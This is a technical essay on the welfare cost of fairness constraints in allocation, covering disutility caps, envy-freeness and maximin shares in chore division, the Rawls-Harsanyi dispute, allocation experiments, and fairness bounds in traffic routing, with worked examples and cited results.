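The division with the lowest total disutility gives Ann chores 4 to 6, Ben chore 3 and Cat chores 1 and 2. Ben's disutility is 0.001 and everyone else's is zero. But Ben would prefer Cat's share, which would give him no disutility, so the division isn't envy-free. Moving chores 1 and 2 between Ben and Cat doesn't remove the envy, and any other way of assigning chores 3 to 6 raises the total to at least 1/6. Requiring envy-freeness therefore multiplies the total by at least 166, and by more if Ben's disutility from chore 3 is smaller. But any cap on individual disutility that can be met allows the lowest-total division, because every division gives somebody at least 0.001.

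Equitability can fail in the same way with only two people. Suppose the first person has a disutility of 0.5 for each of chores a and b and none for c and d. The second has 0.001 for a, none for b, 0.499 for c and 0.5 for d. The lowest total disutility is 0.001, reached by giving a and b to the second person and c and d to the first. Every division that gives the two equal disutility gives each of them 0.5, so the total is 1, which is 1,000 times the minimum. If chores can be divided freely, the price of equitability is exactly $n$, because people can then share a small burden in small pieces.

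Weaker envy rules can still cause unlimited losses. A division is envy-free up to one chore if setting aside a single chore from a person's share would end their envy of anyone else. Sun, Chen and Doan (2023), in *Fairness criteria for allocating indivisible chores*, prove that this rule raises total disutility by at most a factor of 5/4 for two people, but that the increase has no limit for three or more. Teh (2026), in *Closing Gaps in Temporal Fair Division for Chores*, studies chores that arrive one at a time and requires the rule to hold after every arrival. The loss then has no limit even for two people, although in the same example an arbitrarily small relaxation of the rule removes it. A cap on accumulated disutility avoids this timing problem because burdens only add up, so anyone within the cap at the end was within it throughout.

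Caps and comparisons also differ when disutilities have a simple structure. *Allocating Chores with Restricted Additive Costs* (Lin, Wu and Zhou, 2026) considers reviewers who bid on papers. A reviewer has no disutility from a paper they bid on, and the disutility of any other paper depends only on the paper. A strict form of envy-freeness, under which setting aside any one paper must end the envy, can raise the total disutility to twice its minimum, but no higher. A cap that can be met does not raise the total. Papers with bids can go to people who bid on them, and each remaining paper causes the same disutility whoever reviews it, so the system can spread those papers as evenly as possible without raising the total.

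These infinite ratios come from dividing by a total close to zero. *A Fair Allocation is Approximately Optimal for Indivisible Chores, or Is It?* (Li, Sun and Xing, 2024) instead measures the difference between the totals, again with each person's disutility for all the chores set at 1. Requiring envy-freeness up to one chore then adds at most 1 to total disutility, however many people there are. The additive bound for a cap of $1/n$ is similar, at $1 - 1/n$.

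Even when the loss is measured by subtraction, it can be large under some rules. Equitability up to any chore requires that, after setting aside any single chore from a person's share, that person bears no more disutility than anyone else. Li and colleagues construct a case where the lowest possible total disutility is close to zero, but under this rule each person must take the one chore that accounts for almost all of their disutility. The additive loss approaches $n$, the maximum possible on this scale.

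### When each person has a different cap

The limit of $n$ depends on everyone having the same cap. If person $i$ has a cap of $D_i$, the total disutility under the caps can be as high as the sum of all the $D_i$, while the optimum may be only just above the smallest $D_i$. Suppose one person has a cap of 0.01 and another has a cap of 1. The first could do a job with a disutility of 0.02, but that exceeds their cap, so the job goes to the second, who bears 1. The total is then 50 times the optimum with only two people, and a smaller first cap would allow a larger ratio.

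Li, Li and Wu (2021), in *Almost (Weighted) Proportional Allocations for Indivisible Chores*, found this pattern for a relaxed form of proportionality, in which each person's burden is assessed after setting aside one chore. Requiring it can raise the total burden by a factor of order $n$, the number of people, when everyone has the same obligation, and by an unlimited factor when obligations differ.

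Capping each person's disutility at their maximin share limits the increase in total disutility more tightly. A person's maximin share is the disutility they would bear if they divided the chores into $n$ piles as evenly as they could and then got the worst pile. It is never below $1/n$, and it is higher for someone who finds one chore very bad. Sun and colleagues show that these caps raise the total to at most $n^2$ times the optimum, and in some cases to $n/2$ times. In their example with ten people, one person has a combined disutility of slightly more than 0.1 for two particular chores, and everyone else has a disutility of 0.5 for each of them. The first person's cap is 0.1, so one of the two chores has to go to someone whose cap is 0.5. The total rises to about 0.5, roughly five times the optimum.

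For three or more people, it may be impossible to keep everyone within their maximin share at once. Everyone can always be kept within twice their share, and Sun and colleagues prove that doing so raises total disutility to at most $n$ times the optimum. In their proof, people take turns picking the chore they mind least, which keeps everyone below twice their maximin share. If the order is random, each person's expected disutility is at most $1/n$, so at least one order gives a total of 1 or less. If the optimum breaks one of the caps, its total is more than $1/n$, so that order's total is less than $n$ times as large.

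Sun and Li (2024), in *Allocating Contiguous Blocks of Indivisible Chores Fairly*, also require each person to get an unbroken run of chores along a line, as might happen with maintenance jobs on a railway. Maximin share fairness then increases total disutility by at most a factor of $3n$.

Personal caps can also hurt the worst-off person. In one example with ten people, the division that is best for the worst-off gives one person three chores, for a disutility just over 0.1, which is slightly more than this person's maximin share. Keeping this person within that share means passing a chore to somebody who has a disutility of 0.5 for it, so the largest burden in the group becomes about five times as heavy. A common cap can't do this, because if it binds, it lowers the largest disutility below its level at the utilitarian optimum.

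The table gives the worst-case cost ratios for chores. Where two figures appear, the true worst case lies between them.

| Rule | Chores | Two people | Three or more people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of $1/n$ (proportionality) | Divisible | 9/8 | $(n+1)^2/4n$ to $n$ |
| Cap of $1/n$ (proportionality) | Indivisible | 2 | $n$ |
| Maximin share | Indivisible | 2 | $n/2$ to $n^2$ |
| Twice the maximin share | Indivisible | 1 | $(n+3)/6$ to $n$ |
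| Maximin share | Indivisible, in unbroken runs | 2 | $(n+2)/4$ to $3n$ |
| Equitability | Divisible | 2 | $n$ |
| Equitability | Indivisible | No limit | No limit |
| Envy-freeness | Indivisible | 2 | No limit |
| Envy-freeness up to one chore | Indivisible | 5/4 | No limit |

The figures for proportionality leave out cases in which no division meets the cap.

### Where zero is set

As the ten streets showed, the relative loss depends on how well off people would be without the harm. The bounds on harm turn this into a general limit. If the average baseline is $v$ and the cap $D$ is no higher than $v$, the relative loss is

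$$\frac{T_D - T^{*}}{nv - T^{*}} \ \le\ \frac{(n-1)D}{nv - D} \ \le\ \frac{D}{v}.$$

The first step replaces $T_D$ with its upper bound, $nD$, and $T^{*}$ with its lower bound, $D$, and each replacement can only make the fraction larger. For the ten streets, the middle expression gives 89.0% with a baseline of 10 units and 0.81% with a baseline of 1,000, both very close to the actual losses.

A cap set at a hundredth of the baseline can therefore never reduce total utility by more than 1%, however many people there are, though how reassuring this is depends on the choice of baseline.

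When totals can be close to zero, no ratio has a limit. With a baseline of 1.01 per street, total utility under plan A is only 0.1, and switching to plan B loses 800 times that amount. The cost ratio has the same problem if some people gain from the decision. Suppose plan A makes the other nine streets quieter, and each gain counts as a disutility of −1.1. Total disutility under plan A is then 0.1, and the cost ratio for ten streets is 900. If each gain is 1.2 instead, the total is −0.8 and the ratio is a meaningless −112.5.

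Scaling everyone's total to 1 doesn't prevent this when good and bad items are mixed. *Weighted Fair Division of Indivisible Mixed Manna* (2026) gives a family of two-person examples in which both people value the whole collection at 1. For any whole number $k \ge 2$, the greatest total utility is $(k+4)/3$, but envy-freeness up to one item allows at most 5/3. The ratio grows without limit because large gains and large losses can still sum to 1. Envy-freeness up to one item compares people, but the street example shows that a cap has the same problem.

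Moving the zero point of the disutility scale changes the general limit on the additive loss, $(n-1)D$, but not the loss itself. For example, counting 10 units of ordinary traffic on every street raises the equivalent cap to 19 and the limit from 81 to 171, but the loss is still 80. It is therefore best to measure each person's disutility from the lowest level they could have. If some people can gain up to $b$ units each, the limit becomes $(n-1)(D+b)$.

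The operator's additive bound, $n(D - \bar d)$, doesn't depend on where zero is set, because moving zero changes the cap and the average by the same amount. The bound for the ten streets is therefore 80 with or without the ordinary traffic. It also holds when some disutilities are negative, because the total under the cap is still at most $nD$.

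## How much does a looser cap save?

A decision-maker can set the cap anywhere between $D^{*}$, the tightest possible cap, and $D_0$, the largest individual disutility at the utilitarian optimum. If the available plans can be mixed, tightening the cap by some fraction of the distance from $D_0$ to $D^{*}$ reduces welfare by at most that fraction of the loss at $D^{*}$.

### The trade-off curve

The least total disutility, $T_D$, never rises as the cap loosens, because every option that meets a tight cap also meets a looser one. Because options can be mixed, $T_D$ is also a convex function of the cap, so each further loosening of the same size saves no more than the one before.

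To see why, take the best option under a cap of $D_1$ and the best under a cap of $D_2$. Use the first for a share $\theta$ of the time and the second for the rest. Each person's average disutility is then at most $\theta D_1 + (1-\theta) D_2$, so the mixture meets a cap at that level. Its total is the same weighted average of the two totals, and the best option under the new cap can't do worse:

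$$T_{\theta D_1 + (1-\theta) D_2} \ \le\ \theta\, T_{D_1} + (1-\theta)\, T_{D_2}.$$

Now let $D_1 = D^{*}$ and $D_2 = D_0$. A cap that lies a share $\theta$ of the way from $D_0$ to $D^{*}$ satisfies

$$T_D - T^{*} \ \le\ \theta\,\bigl(T_{D^{*}} - T^{*}\bigr).$$

In the ten-street example, suppose the system uses plan A on a share $p$ of days and plan B on the others, and that the cap applies to each street's daily average. The busy street averages $9 + p$ units, so a cap of $D$ allows $p = D - 9$. For caps between 9 and 10, the total is

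$$T_D = 10p + 90(1-p) = 90 - 80(D - 9).$$

Loosening the cap by 0.1 lowers the total by 8 units anywhere in this range. The total is 90 at a cap of 9, 82 at 9.1 and 50 at 9.5. With only these two plans, the total changes linearly with the cap, so half the protection adds exactly half as much to the total.

A third plan can greatly reduce the welfare lost at the halfway point. Suppose plan F puts 9.5 units on the busy street and 5.5 on a second street, for a total of 15. A cap of 9.5 now causes a loss of 5 units instead of 40, a sixteenth of the full loss of 80. The last half unit of protection accounts for the other 75.

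### The shadow price

The shadow price is the rate at which total disutility falls as the cap is loosened. It is 80 in the two-plan case. With plan F, it is 150 for caps between 9 and 9.5 and 10 for caps between 9.5 and 10. Planners routinely estimate such figures. For example, *Sensitivity Analysis*, from the manual for the optimisation program MOSEK, shows how to estimate what extra machine capacity is worth to a factory.

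The curve is convex, so if the shadow price at the present cap is $\lambda$, loosening the cap by any amount $\delta$ reduces the welfare cost by at most $\lambda\delta$, and tightening it by $\delta$ increases that cost by at least $\lambda\delta$. An operator can therefore rule out some changes without solving the problem again.

The shadow price also depends only on people who are at the cap. At a cap of 9.5 in the two-plan case, the busy street bears 9.5 units and each of the other nine bears 4.5. Raising the cap for those nine would save nothing, and raising it for the busy street alone would save as much as raising it for all ten streets.

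A cap always adds less than $(n-1)D$ to total disutility, but its shadow price, the disutility added per unit taken off the cap, has no upper bound. In the earlier variant where plan A puts 9.01 units on the busy street, lowering the cap by the last hundredth of a unit adds 80.99 units of disutility, a rate of 8,099 per unit.

### When plans cannot be mixed

Suppose the system must pick plan A or plan B once and keep to it. Total disutility is then 90 for every cap from 9 up to just under 10, and it drops to 10 when the cap reaches 10. Loosening the cap halfway, from 9 to 9.5, doesn't reduce the total at all, so the guarantee about partly loosening the cap fails.

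The shadow price is misleading here because it is zero just before the drop, which could lead an operator to think that loosening the cap is pointless. Listing the largest disutility under each plan is safer, because the total can change only at those values. The list also shows where an operator can add protection without raising the total, for example by tightening a cap of 9.9 to 9.

The steps are smaller when the decision can be divided into parts. If the system chooses a plan separately on each of ten days and the cap applies to the ten-day average, the curve has ten steps of 8 units instead of one step of 80.

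### Expected harm and actual harm

Suppose the lorries in plan A could use any of the ten streets with the same effect, and the system picks one street for them at random instead of always using the same one. Each street then has a one-in-ten chance of bearing 10 units, so its expected disutility is 1. The total is still 10, the lowest possible. Capping expected disutility at 9, or even at 1, therefore doesn't raise the total. A cap of 9 on actual disutility still rules out the lottery, because one street will certainly bear 10 units, so the lowest total available is again plan B's 90.

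This works whenever people are interchangeable in this way. Drawing lots for the places in the utilitarian optimum gives everyone an expected disutility of $T^{*}/n$. No rule can give everyone less, since the total can't fall below $T^{*}$. Even the tightest possible cap on expected disutility therefore doesn't raise total disutility.

The argument for capping expected disutility is that all ten streets would prefer the lottery beforehand, because each would face an expected disutility of 1 instead of a certain 9. A cap on actual outcomes forces a plan on them that they all consider worse. A strict cap on outcomes also has trouble with small risks. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, imagines someone choosing between a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. Judging each choice by its worst possible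 outcome means refusing the Chicago job, however unlikely a crash is. A cap on every possible outcome also rules out the Chicago job if death exceeds the cap. To be usable, such a cap must ignore risks below some probability.

The argument for capping actual disutility is that a lottery changes who suffers the harm but doesn't reduce it. If noise damages people's health at 9 units, the lottery guarantees that the residents of one street will be harmed, even though they had a fair chance of avoiding it. An inspector can also measure what happened to each street, whereas an expected value is accurate only if the probabilities used to calculate it are.

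The choice depends largely on whether harms average out over time. With a new draw every day, each street would have lorries on about 36 days a year. For lost sleep, the yearly average may be what matters, and the lottery would keep that average close to 1 unit a day. For an injury that a single bad day can cause, the cap has to apply to each day.

### α-fairness

Another way to move between the two extremes is to give worse-off people more weight in the total. α-fairness does this with a single number, $\alpha$, and picks the option that maximises

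$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{u_j^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha \ne 1), \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \log u_j \quad (\alpha = 1).$$

If one person has half as much utility as another, a small gain for the first counts $2^{\alpha}$ times as much as the same gain for the second, or twice as much at $\alpha = 1$ and four times at $\alpha = 2$. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the utilitarian optimum and setting it to 1 gives proportional fairness. As $\alpha$ grows, the solution approaches max-min fairness.

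Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, extended their earlier bounds to the whole family. Under the same assumptions as the theorem on max-min fairness, the relative loss is at most

$$1 - \min_{1 \le x \le n} \frac{x^{1+1/\alpha} + n - x}{x^{1+1/\alpha} + (n-x)\,x}.$$

In the worst case, the share of total utility that remains shrinks in proportion to $n^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the group grows. At $\alpha = 1/2$ this is $n^{-1/3}$, so making the group a thousand times larger reduces the share to about a tenth of its previous value. Under max-min fairness, the share would fall to about a thousandth.

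Bertsimas and colleagues also bounded the opposite loss, how far the lowest utility falls below its max-min level. For four parties, $\alpha = 1$ can lose up to 25% of the total utility and 56% of the lowest utility. At $\alpha = 2$ the limits are about 30% and 32%, so they suggest $\alpha = 2$ to a manager who wants to balance the two losses.

They tested the method on US air traffic, with four airlines, 54 airports and about 4,000 flights a day. An airline's utility was the minutes of delay it saved compared with the existing rule, which assigns landing and take-off slots in the order of the original schedule. The table shows the results for 13 May 2005, a day of severe weather, alongside the theoretical limit for four parties.

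| Rule | Total minutes saved | Smallest saving by an airline | Relative loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian ($\alpha = 0$) | 4,230 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 4,020 | 802.5 | 5.0% | 18.3% |
| Proportional fairness ($\alpha = 1$) | 3,952.5 | 892.5 | 6.6% | 25% |
| $\alpha = 2$ | 3,907.5 | 930 | 7.6% | 29.9% |
| Max-min fairness | 3,870 | 967.5 | 8.5% | 36% |

The utilitarian schedule saved one airline nothing. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.5 raised the smallest saving to 83% of its highest possible level, with 58% of the full welfare loss. On the second day, 27 July 2006, the same setting raised the smallest saving 86% of the way to that level, but with 88% of the full loss, so the first steps towards fairness do not always lose less welfare than later ones.

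A manager who relied on the worst-case limits and would accept a loss of up to 20% would have chosen $\alpha = 0.5$, but full max-min fairness would have lost only 8.5% on the first day and 5.6% on the second. The limits were closer to the actual losses when Bertsimas and colleagues counted passengers' delays instead of flights'. Two of the airlines carried about 1.6 times as many passengers per flight as the others, and max-min fairness lost 31% of the total on the first day and 27% on the second.

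These percentages are shares of the time saved. On the first day, max-min fairness increased the remaining delay by less than 1%, because even the utilitarian schedule left more than 42,000 minutes of delay.

As with max-min fairness, a floor set at the lowest utility in the α-fair option never loses more of the total than that option does. On the first day, a floor of 930 minutes would therefore have lost at most 7.6% of the total. α-fairness may lose more, but it also favours badly-off people above the floor. However, it doesn't guarantee anyone a particular amount in advance.

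### Harsanyi's objection and Rawls's reply

Whether the tightest cap is ever worth the welfare it sacrifices resembles a dispute between the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Both asked what rules people would choose for their society if they didn't know what position they would have in it. Harsanyi assumed they had an equal chance of being anyone and concluded that they would choose the rules with the highest average utility. Rawls argued for the difference principle, which requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, once everyone has equal basic liberties and fair opportunities.

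Harsanyi objects that this gives the worst-off person absolute priority, however small their gain and however large the loss to everyone else. In one of his examples, a doctor has only enough antibiotic to treat one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would live only a few months longer with treatment. Harsanyi says the difference principle would require the doctor to treat the cancer patient because that patient is worse off.

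Rawls (1999) also states this objection in *A Theory of Justice*. He writes that it seems extraordinary that the justice of giving the better-off a billion dollars more should depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose a penny. He compares an option that yields 0 or $n$ with one that yields $1/n$ or 1. If these are the utilities of two people and $n$ is 1,000, maximising the lower utility raises one person from 0 to 0.001 but reduces the total from 1,000 to 1.001.

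Rawls replies that such choices don't arise in the cases the principle is meant for. It applies to the basic structure of society, not to dividing amounts of something among given individuals. In a society with equal liberties and open opportunities, he expects that the better-off's higher prospects will cover the cost of things like training, which benefit everyone. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), he adds that the principle of fairness is very different from the rule of judging a risky choice by its worst outcome. The Chicago job example therefore counts against the rule about risk, not the difference principle.

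The same article calls maximin "a macro not a micro principle", which would put the doctor's choice outside its scope. Harsanyi replies that he sees no reason why moral principles should change once a decision involves more than some number of people. A country faces the same choice when it decides whether scarce medical staff should go first to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill, and its decision may affect hundreds of thousands of people.

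For an allocation system, Harsanyi's argument is stronger than Rawls's. Rawls's reply assumes that the trade-off curve is never extremely steep, but it was extremely steep in the freight example where plan A put 9.01 units on the busy street. Rawls also says his principle doesn't apply to divisions among given individuals, and routing freight is such a division. His reply therefore defends the difference principle but gives a planner no reason to adopt the tightest cap.

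Knowing the curve wouldn't settle the wider dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that their disagreement comes from different moral ideals, not from a mistake in decision theory. Harsanyi uses equal chances to express impersonality, while Rawls leaves out probabilities to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality.

### What people chose in experiments

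Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey tested Rawls's prediction that people would unanimously choose the difference principle in *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (1987). *Choosing Justice* (Frohlich and Oppenheimer, 1992) reports the larger series of experiments that followed, with students in Canada, the United States and Poland.

Each group of five read about four principles for distributing income:

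- the highest possible floor, meaning the income of the poorest class
- the highest average
- the highest average subject to a floor
- the highest average subject to a limit on the gap between richest and poorest

For the last two, the group also had to choose the amount. After passing a test on the principles, the students practised with payments of $1 for every $10,000 of income. They then discussed the choice as a group and voted in secret, and a principle won only if the vote was unanimous. In most of the experiments, the experimenters assigned students to income classes at random after the vote, so nobody knew in advance which principle would pay them best.

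One practice problem offered them four income distributions with floors of $12,000, $13,000, $14,000 and $15,000. If the five income classes are equally large, the average incomes are $21,600, $20,000, $21,200 and $18,200 respectively. Raising the floor from $12,000 to $14,000 then lowers average income by $400, and raising it to $15,000 lowers the average by another $3,000.

About 78% of the 81 groups that reached a decision chose the highest average subject to a floor. Ten chose the highest average with no floor, and only one chose the highest floor. The average floor was about $10,300 to $11,300 at the three North American sites and about $19,700 in Poland. Seven groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly stopped discussion after five minutes.

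Frohlich and Oppenheimer varied the design to see whether the result would hold. Some groups had higher stakes, some began with a $40 credit and chose how to share losses from it, and some received instructions that didn't mention justice. The floor remained the most popular choice overall. In the recorded discussions, students often worried about people going hungry, but also about weakening the incentive to work.

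These results count more clearly against the difference principle than against Harsanyi. His theory maximises average utility, but the students chose among distributions of money. If an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, someone who wants the highest average utility may also want a floor on income. The students may also have wanted the floor as insurance, since their own payments were at risk, although the sums were small.

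The experiments also bear on the difference between expected and actual harm. Random assignment gave every member of a group the same expected payment under any given principle, so a floor on expected income would have added nothing to the principle of maximizing average income. Most groups still wanted a floor on what people actually received.

### What an intermediate cap concedes

Under an intermediate cap, the worst-off person's interests can be outweighed, as in Harsanyi's view. With time-sharing between plans A and B, for example, a cap of 9.5 leaves the busy street half a unit worse off than it could be, to save 40 units in total. Below the cap, a unit of disutility counts the same whoever bears it. But no saving in the total, however large, can justify pushing someone above the cap, which is a concession to Rawls.

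Harsanyi's objection still applies at the cap itself, where the rule gives absolute priority to avoiding a tiny excess. If plans can be mixed, though, keeping away from the tightest cap limits the rate of sacrifice. The curve is never steeper at $D$ than it is on average between $D^{*}$ and $D$. Combining this with the earlier limit of $n$ times the cap on the total shows that, for a binding cap,

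$$\text{shadow price} \ <\ \frac{(n-1)\,D^{*}}{D - D^{*}}.$$

If the cap is 10% above the tightest possible level, lowering it by a small amount reduces welfare by at most about $10(n-1)$ times that amount. For ten streets, this limit is 90, and the actual shadow price at a cap of 9.9 is 80. Rates as high as 8,099 can occur only when the cap is very close to $D^{*}$.

Rawls considered a similar compromise for society as a whole, one that keeps the basic liberties and fair opportunities, guarantees everyone a minimum, and otherwise maximises average utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*, he conceded that this was much harder to argue against than utilitarianism without a minimum. His main objection was that it still lets the better-off gain at the expense of the worst-off, as long as nobody falls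 below the minimum. He feared this would leave some people feeling they had no real part in society. He also expected endless disagreement about where to set the minimum, which the difference principle settles by making it as high as possible.

The trade-off curve can narrow that disagreement. Suppose the people choosing a cap can say how many extra units of total disutility they would accept to lower the worst burden by one unit. They should tighten the cap until the shadow price exceeds that number. With plans A, B and F and mixing allowed, anyone whose answer lies between 10 and 150 would choose the same cap, 9.5.

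## When does the loss stay small however many people are affected?

In road traffic, capping the longest journey time raises the average by at most a third, even with millions of drivers, if everyone travels between the same two places and delays grow linearly with traffic. *Fast, Fair, and Efficient Flows in Networks* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2007) proves this bound using the structure of the traffic problem. The general bound for harms is a factor of $n$, the number of people, which would allow almost any loss with millions of drivers.

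### The traffic model

The travel time on each road depends on its traffic. In the model, traffic is a continuous flow, so a single driver has no noticeable effect on others. Each driver's disutility is their travel time from origin to destination. Delays are linear if a road with $x$ units of traffic takes $qx + r$ minutes, where $q$ and $r$ are non-negative and can differ between roads.

The utilitarian optimum minimises the average journey time, and the minimax solution minimises the longest. In a third traffic pattern, the equilibrium, no driver could arrive sooner by changing routes. This is the usual model of drivers choosing their own routes. With one origin and one destination, all journeys in an equilibrium take equally long, because anyone on a slower route would switch.

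Correa and colleagues use the equilibrium as a stepping stone between the other two:

$$\text{average}_{\text{minimax}} \le \text{longest}_{\text{minimax}} \le \text{longest}_{\text{equilibrium}} = \text{average}_{\text{equilibrium}} \le \tfrac{4}{3}\,\text{average}_{\text{optimum}}.$$

The average journey time in the minimax solution can't exceed its longest journey time, which is no greater than the longest at equilibrium. All equilibrium journeys take the same time, so the longest equals the average. An earlier theorem by Roughgarden and Tardos on the price of anarchy then bounds the equilibrium average relative to the lowest possible average.

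That theorem has a short proof. Let $f_a$ be the traffic on road $a$ in the equilibrium and $g_a$ the traffic at the optimum. If every road kept its equilibrium delay, moving drivers from the first pattern to the second couldn't reduce total travel time, because everyone already has a fastest route. Therefore

$$\sum_a f_a(q_a f_a + r_a) \le \sum_a g_a(q_a f_a + r_a) = \sum_a g_a(q_a g_a + r_a) + \sum_a q_a g_a(f_a - g_a).$$

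The last sum is at most a quarter of the equilibrium total, since $g_a(f_a - g_a)$ never exceeds $f_a^2/4$. So three quarters of the equilibrium total is at most the optimal total, which means the equilibrium total is at most 4/3 times the optimal total.

Like the earlier bounds, the 4/3 limit also holds for looser caps. Finding the minimax solution is NP-hard even with linear delays and a single origin and destination, so no known method is fast on all large networks. An operator can use the equilibrium instead, because it is easy to compute and its longest journey takes at most 4/3 as long as the minimax solution's.

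### Two roads

Suppose drivers can take a main road, with a delay equal to the share $x$ of drivers on it, or a side road that always takes 1.01. The utilitarian optimum puts 50.5% of drivers on the main road, where they take 0.505, and the rest on the side road. The average is

$$0.505^2 + 0.495 \times 1.01 \approx 0.755.$$

A cap of 1 rules out the side road. Everyone then takes the main road, and the average travel time rises to 1, about 1.32 times what it was without the cap. Almost half the drivers save 1% of their travel time, while the others' travel times nearly double. As the side road's delay approaches 1, the ratio approaches 4/3, so the bound is tight.

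With a slower side road, the same cap costs much less:

| Delay on the side road | Drivers on it at the optimum | Average at the optimum | Cost ratio of a cap of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 49.5% | 0.755 | 1.32 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 0.9375 | 1.07 |
| 1.99 | 0.5% | 0.999975 | 1.000025 |

In the last row, the cap halves the longest journey and raises the average by only 0.0025%. If the side road takes 2 or more, no one uses it at the optimum. Correa and colleagues prove more generally that, with linear delays and one origin and destination, the longest journey at the optimum is at most twice as long as under the minimax solution. A cap of $2D^{*}$ or more therefore never binds.

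### Steeper delays

On real roads, delays rise faster than linearly as traffic approaches capacity. If delays are polynomials of degree $p$ with non-negative coefficients, the factor of 4/3 becomes

$$\left(1 - \frac{p}{(p+1)^{1+1/p}}\right)^{-1}.$$

The factor is 1.626 for quadratic delays, 1.896 for cubic ones, and about 2.15 for the fourth-power formula of the US Bureau of Public Roads, which traffic planners often use. It still doesn't depend on the number of drivers, but it grows roughly like $p/\ln p$ for polynomial delays of degree $p$, so no single constant covers all delay functions.

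Suppose the main road's delay is $x^{100}$, which is close to zero until the road is nearly full, and the side road's delay is slightly more than 1. The average delay is lowest when about 4.5% of drivers take the side road, which keeps the main road fast for everyone else. Capping each driver's delay at 1 forces them back onto the main road and makes the average journey about 18 times as long.

### Several origins and destinations

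The constant bound no longer holds when drivers make different trips. Suppose 10,000 commuters can either take a 100-minute detour or cross a bridge, which takes one minute if they all use it and proportionally less if fewer do. One more driver lives 100 minutes from the bridge. At the optimum everyone uses the bridge, so the commuters take about a minute and the distant driver takes 101.

The tightest cap that can be met is just over 100 minutes, and meeting it requires all the commuters to take the detour. The distant driver saves one minute and each commuter loses 99, which makes the average journey about 99 times as long. A longer detour and a more distant driver would raise the ratio further, so no constant limits the loss even when delays are linear.

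The proof fails here because its middle step requires the longest equilibrium journey to equal the average, and the longest is 101 minutes while the average is about one. The equilibrium also stops being a good substitute for the minimax solution. Correa and colleagues give a family of networks with $n$ origins and one destination in which the longest equilibrium journey is close to $n$ times the lowest achievable value.

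The loss stays bounded under a different kind of cap, where the operator promises each driver a journey no longer than the same trip takes in equilibrium. The equilibrium meets all these caps at once. With linear delays, its average journey time is at most 4/3 of the least possible for any number of origins and destinations, so the promise can raise the average by at most a third. In the bridge example, the promise does not raise the average at all, because the optimal routing already meets the caps.

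Personal caps could cause unlimited losses with chores, but here the equilibrium guarantees an inexpensive way to meet them.

Taking turns is another way to share the burden. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair by eliminating price-of-anarchy* (2025) proposes this for connected self-driving cars. If each driver in the two-road example uses the main road on 50.5% of days, each averages 0.755, the lowest possible average. But turn-taking only evens out journeys among drivers travelling between the same two places. In a model of Barcelona, 17% of origin-destination pairs had a longer average journey at the optimum than in equilibrium. The paper adds a constraint to prevent this, but the constraint isn't convex, so solving the resulting problem is left to later work. The paper also suggests that the pairs that gain could compensate the others.

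### The constrained system optimum

Drivers may not accept long detours for the common good. In *System-Optimal Routing of Traffic Flows with User Constraints in Networks with Congestion*, Jahn, Möhring and colleagues (2002) proposed a compromise called the constrained system optimum, the routing with the least total travel time subject to a limit on unfairness. A driver's unfairness is their travel time divided by that of the fastest driver making the same trip.

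Because this ratio is hard to limit directly, Jahn and colleagues restrict which routes drivers can take. They estimate how long each route would take at equilibrium traffic levels and allow only routes within a set percentage of the fastest. The equilibrium satisfies any such limit, so the constrained optimum never has a higher total travel time than the equilibrium. Schulz (2006), in *Efficiency and Fairness of System-Optimal Routing with User Constraints*, analyses the method theoretically and also finds it efficient and fair when routes are measured by their equilibrium travel times.

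The table shows the effect of a 2% tolerance in seven road networks, assuming every driver follows instructions. The second and third columns give the increase in total travel time over the utilitarian optimum. The last two show how far a driver at the 99th percentile was behind the fastest driver on the same trip.

| Network | Increase with 2% tolerance | Increase in equilibrium | Gap with 2% tolerance | Gap at the optimum |
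|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 0.8% | 3.5% | 25.8% | 29.5% |
| Winnipeg | 0.1% | 1.9% | 12.3% | 21.1% |
| Chicago | 0.4% | 2.2% | 12.3% | 23.8% |
| Berlin, whole city | 1.7% | 4.4% | 21.4% | 43.8% |
| Berlin, Neukölln | 3.0% | 9.4% | 30.4% | 55.5% |
| Berlin, Friedrichshain | 5.1% | 15.4% | 65.2% | 106.3% |
| Berlin, three central districts | 2.1% | 6.9% | 29.1% | 47.1% |

In Neukölln, total travel time was 2,653 at the optimum, 2,732 with the tolerance limit and 2,903 in equilibrium. The limit cut the share of drivers who were more than 10% slower than the fastest driver on the same trip from 15.3% to 4.5%. The smallest differences in the table mean little because the computations stopped within 0.5% of the best achievable total.

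The 2% tolerance applies to travel times at equilibrium traffic levels, so actual journeys differed from each other by more than 2% once the system rerouted people and changed the traffic. The result also depends heavily on which travel times the tolerance is based on. When Jahn and colleagues used travel times on empty roads instead, tolerances below 40% gave Neukölln a higher total travel time than the equilibrium did.

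### Limiting average unfairness

*Average Unfairness in Routing Games* (Su, Alanqary and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of limiting actual unfairness. A worst-case limit caps the ratio of the longest travel time on a trip to the shortest, while an average limit caps the ratio of the average travel time to the shortest. The average can't exceed the longest, so any traffic pattern that meets the worst-case limit also meets the average limit at the same tolerance. The average limit therefore never causes a larger loss. On parallel roads between two points, it causes a strictly smaller loss unless the worst-case limit causes none.

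Suppose the side road has a delay of 1.01 and the tolerance is 1%. The worst-case limit forces everyone onto the main road, so the average delay is 1. The average limit allows about 9% of drivers to use the side road, which lowers the average delay to 0.919 and reduces the increase over the optimum from 32% to 22%.

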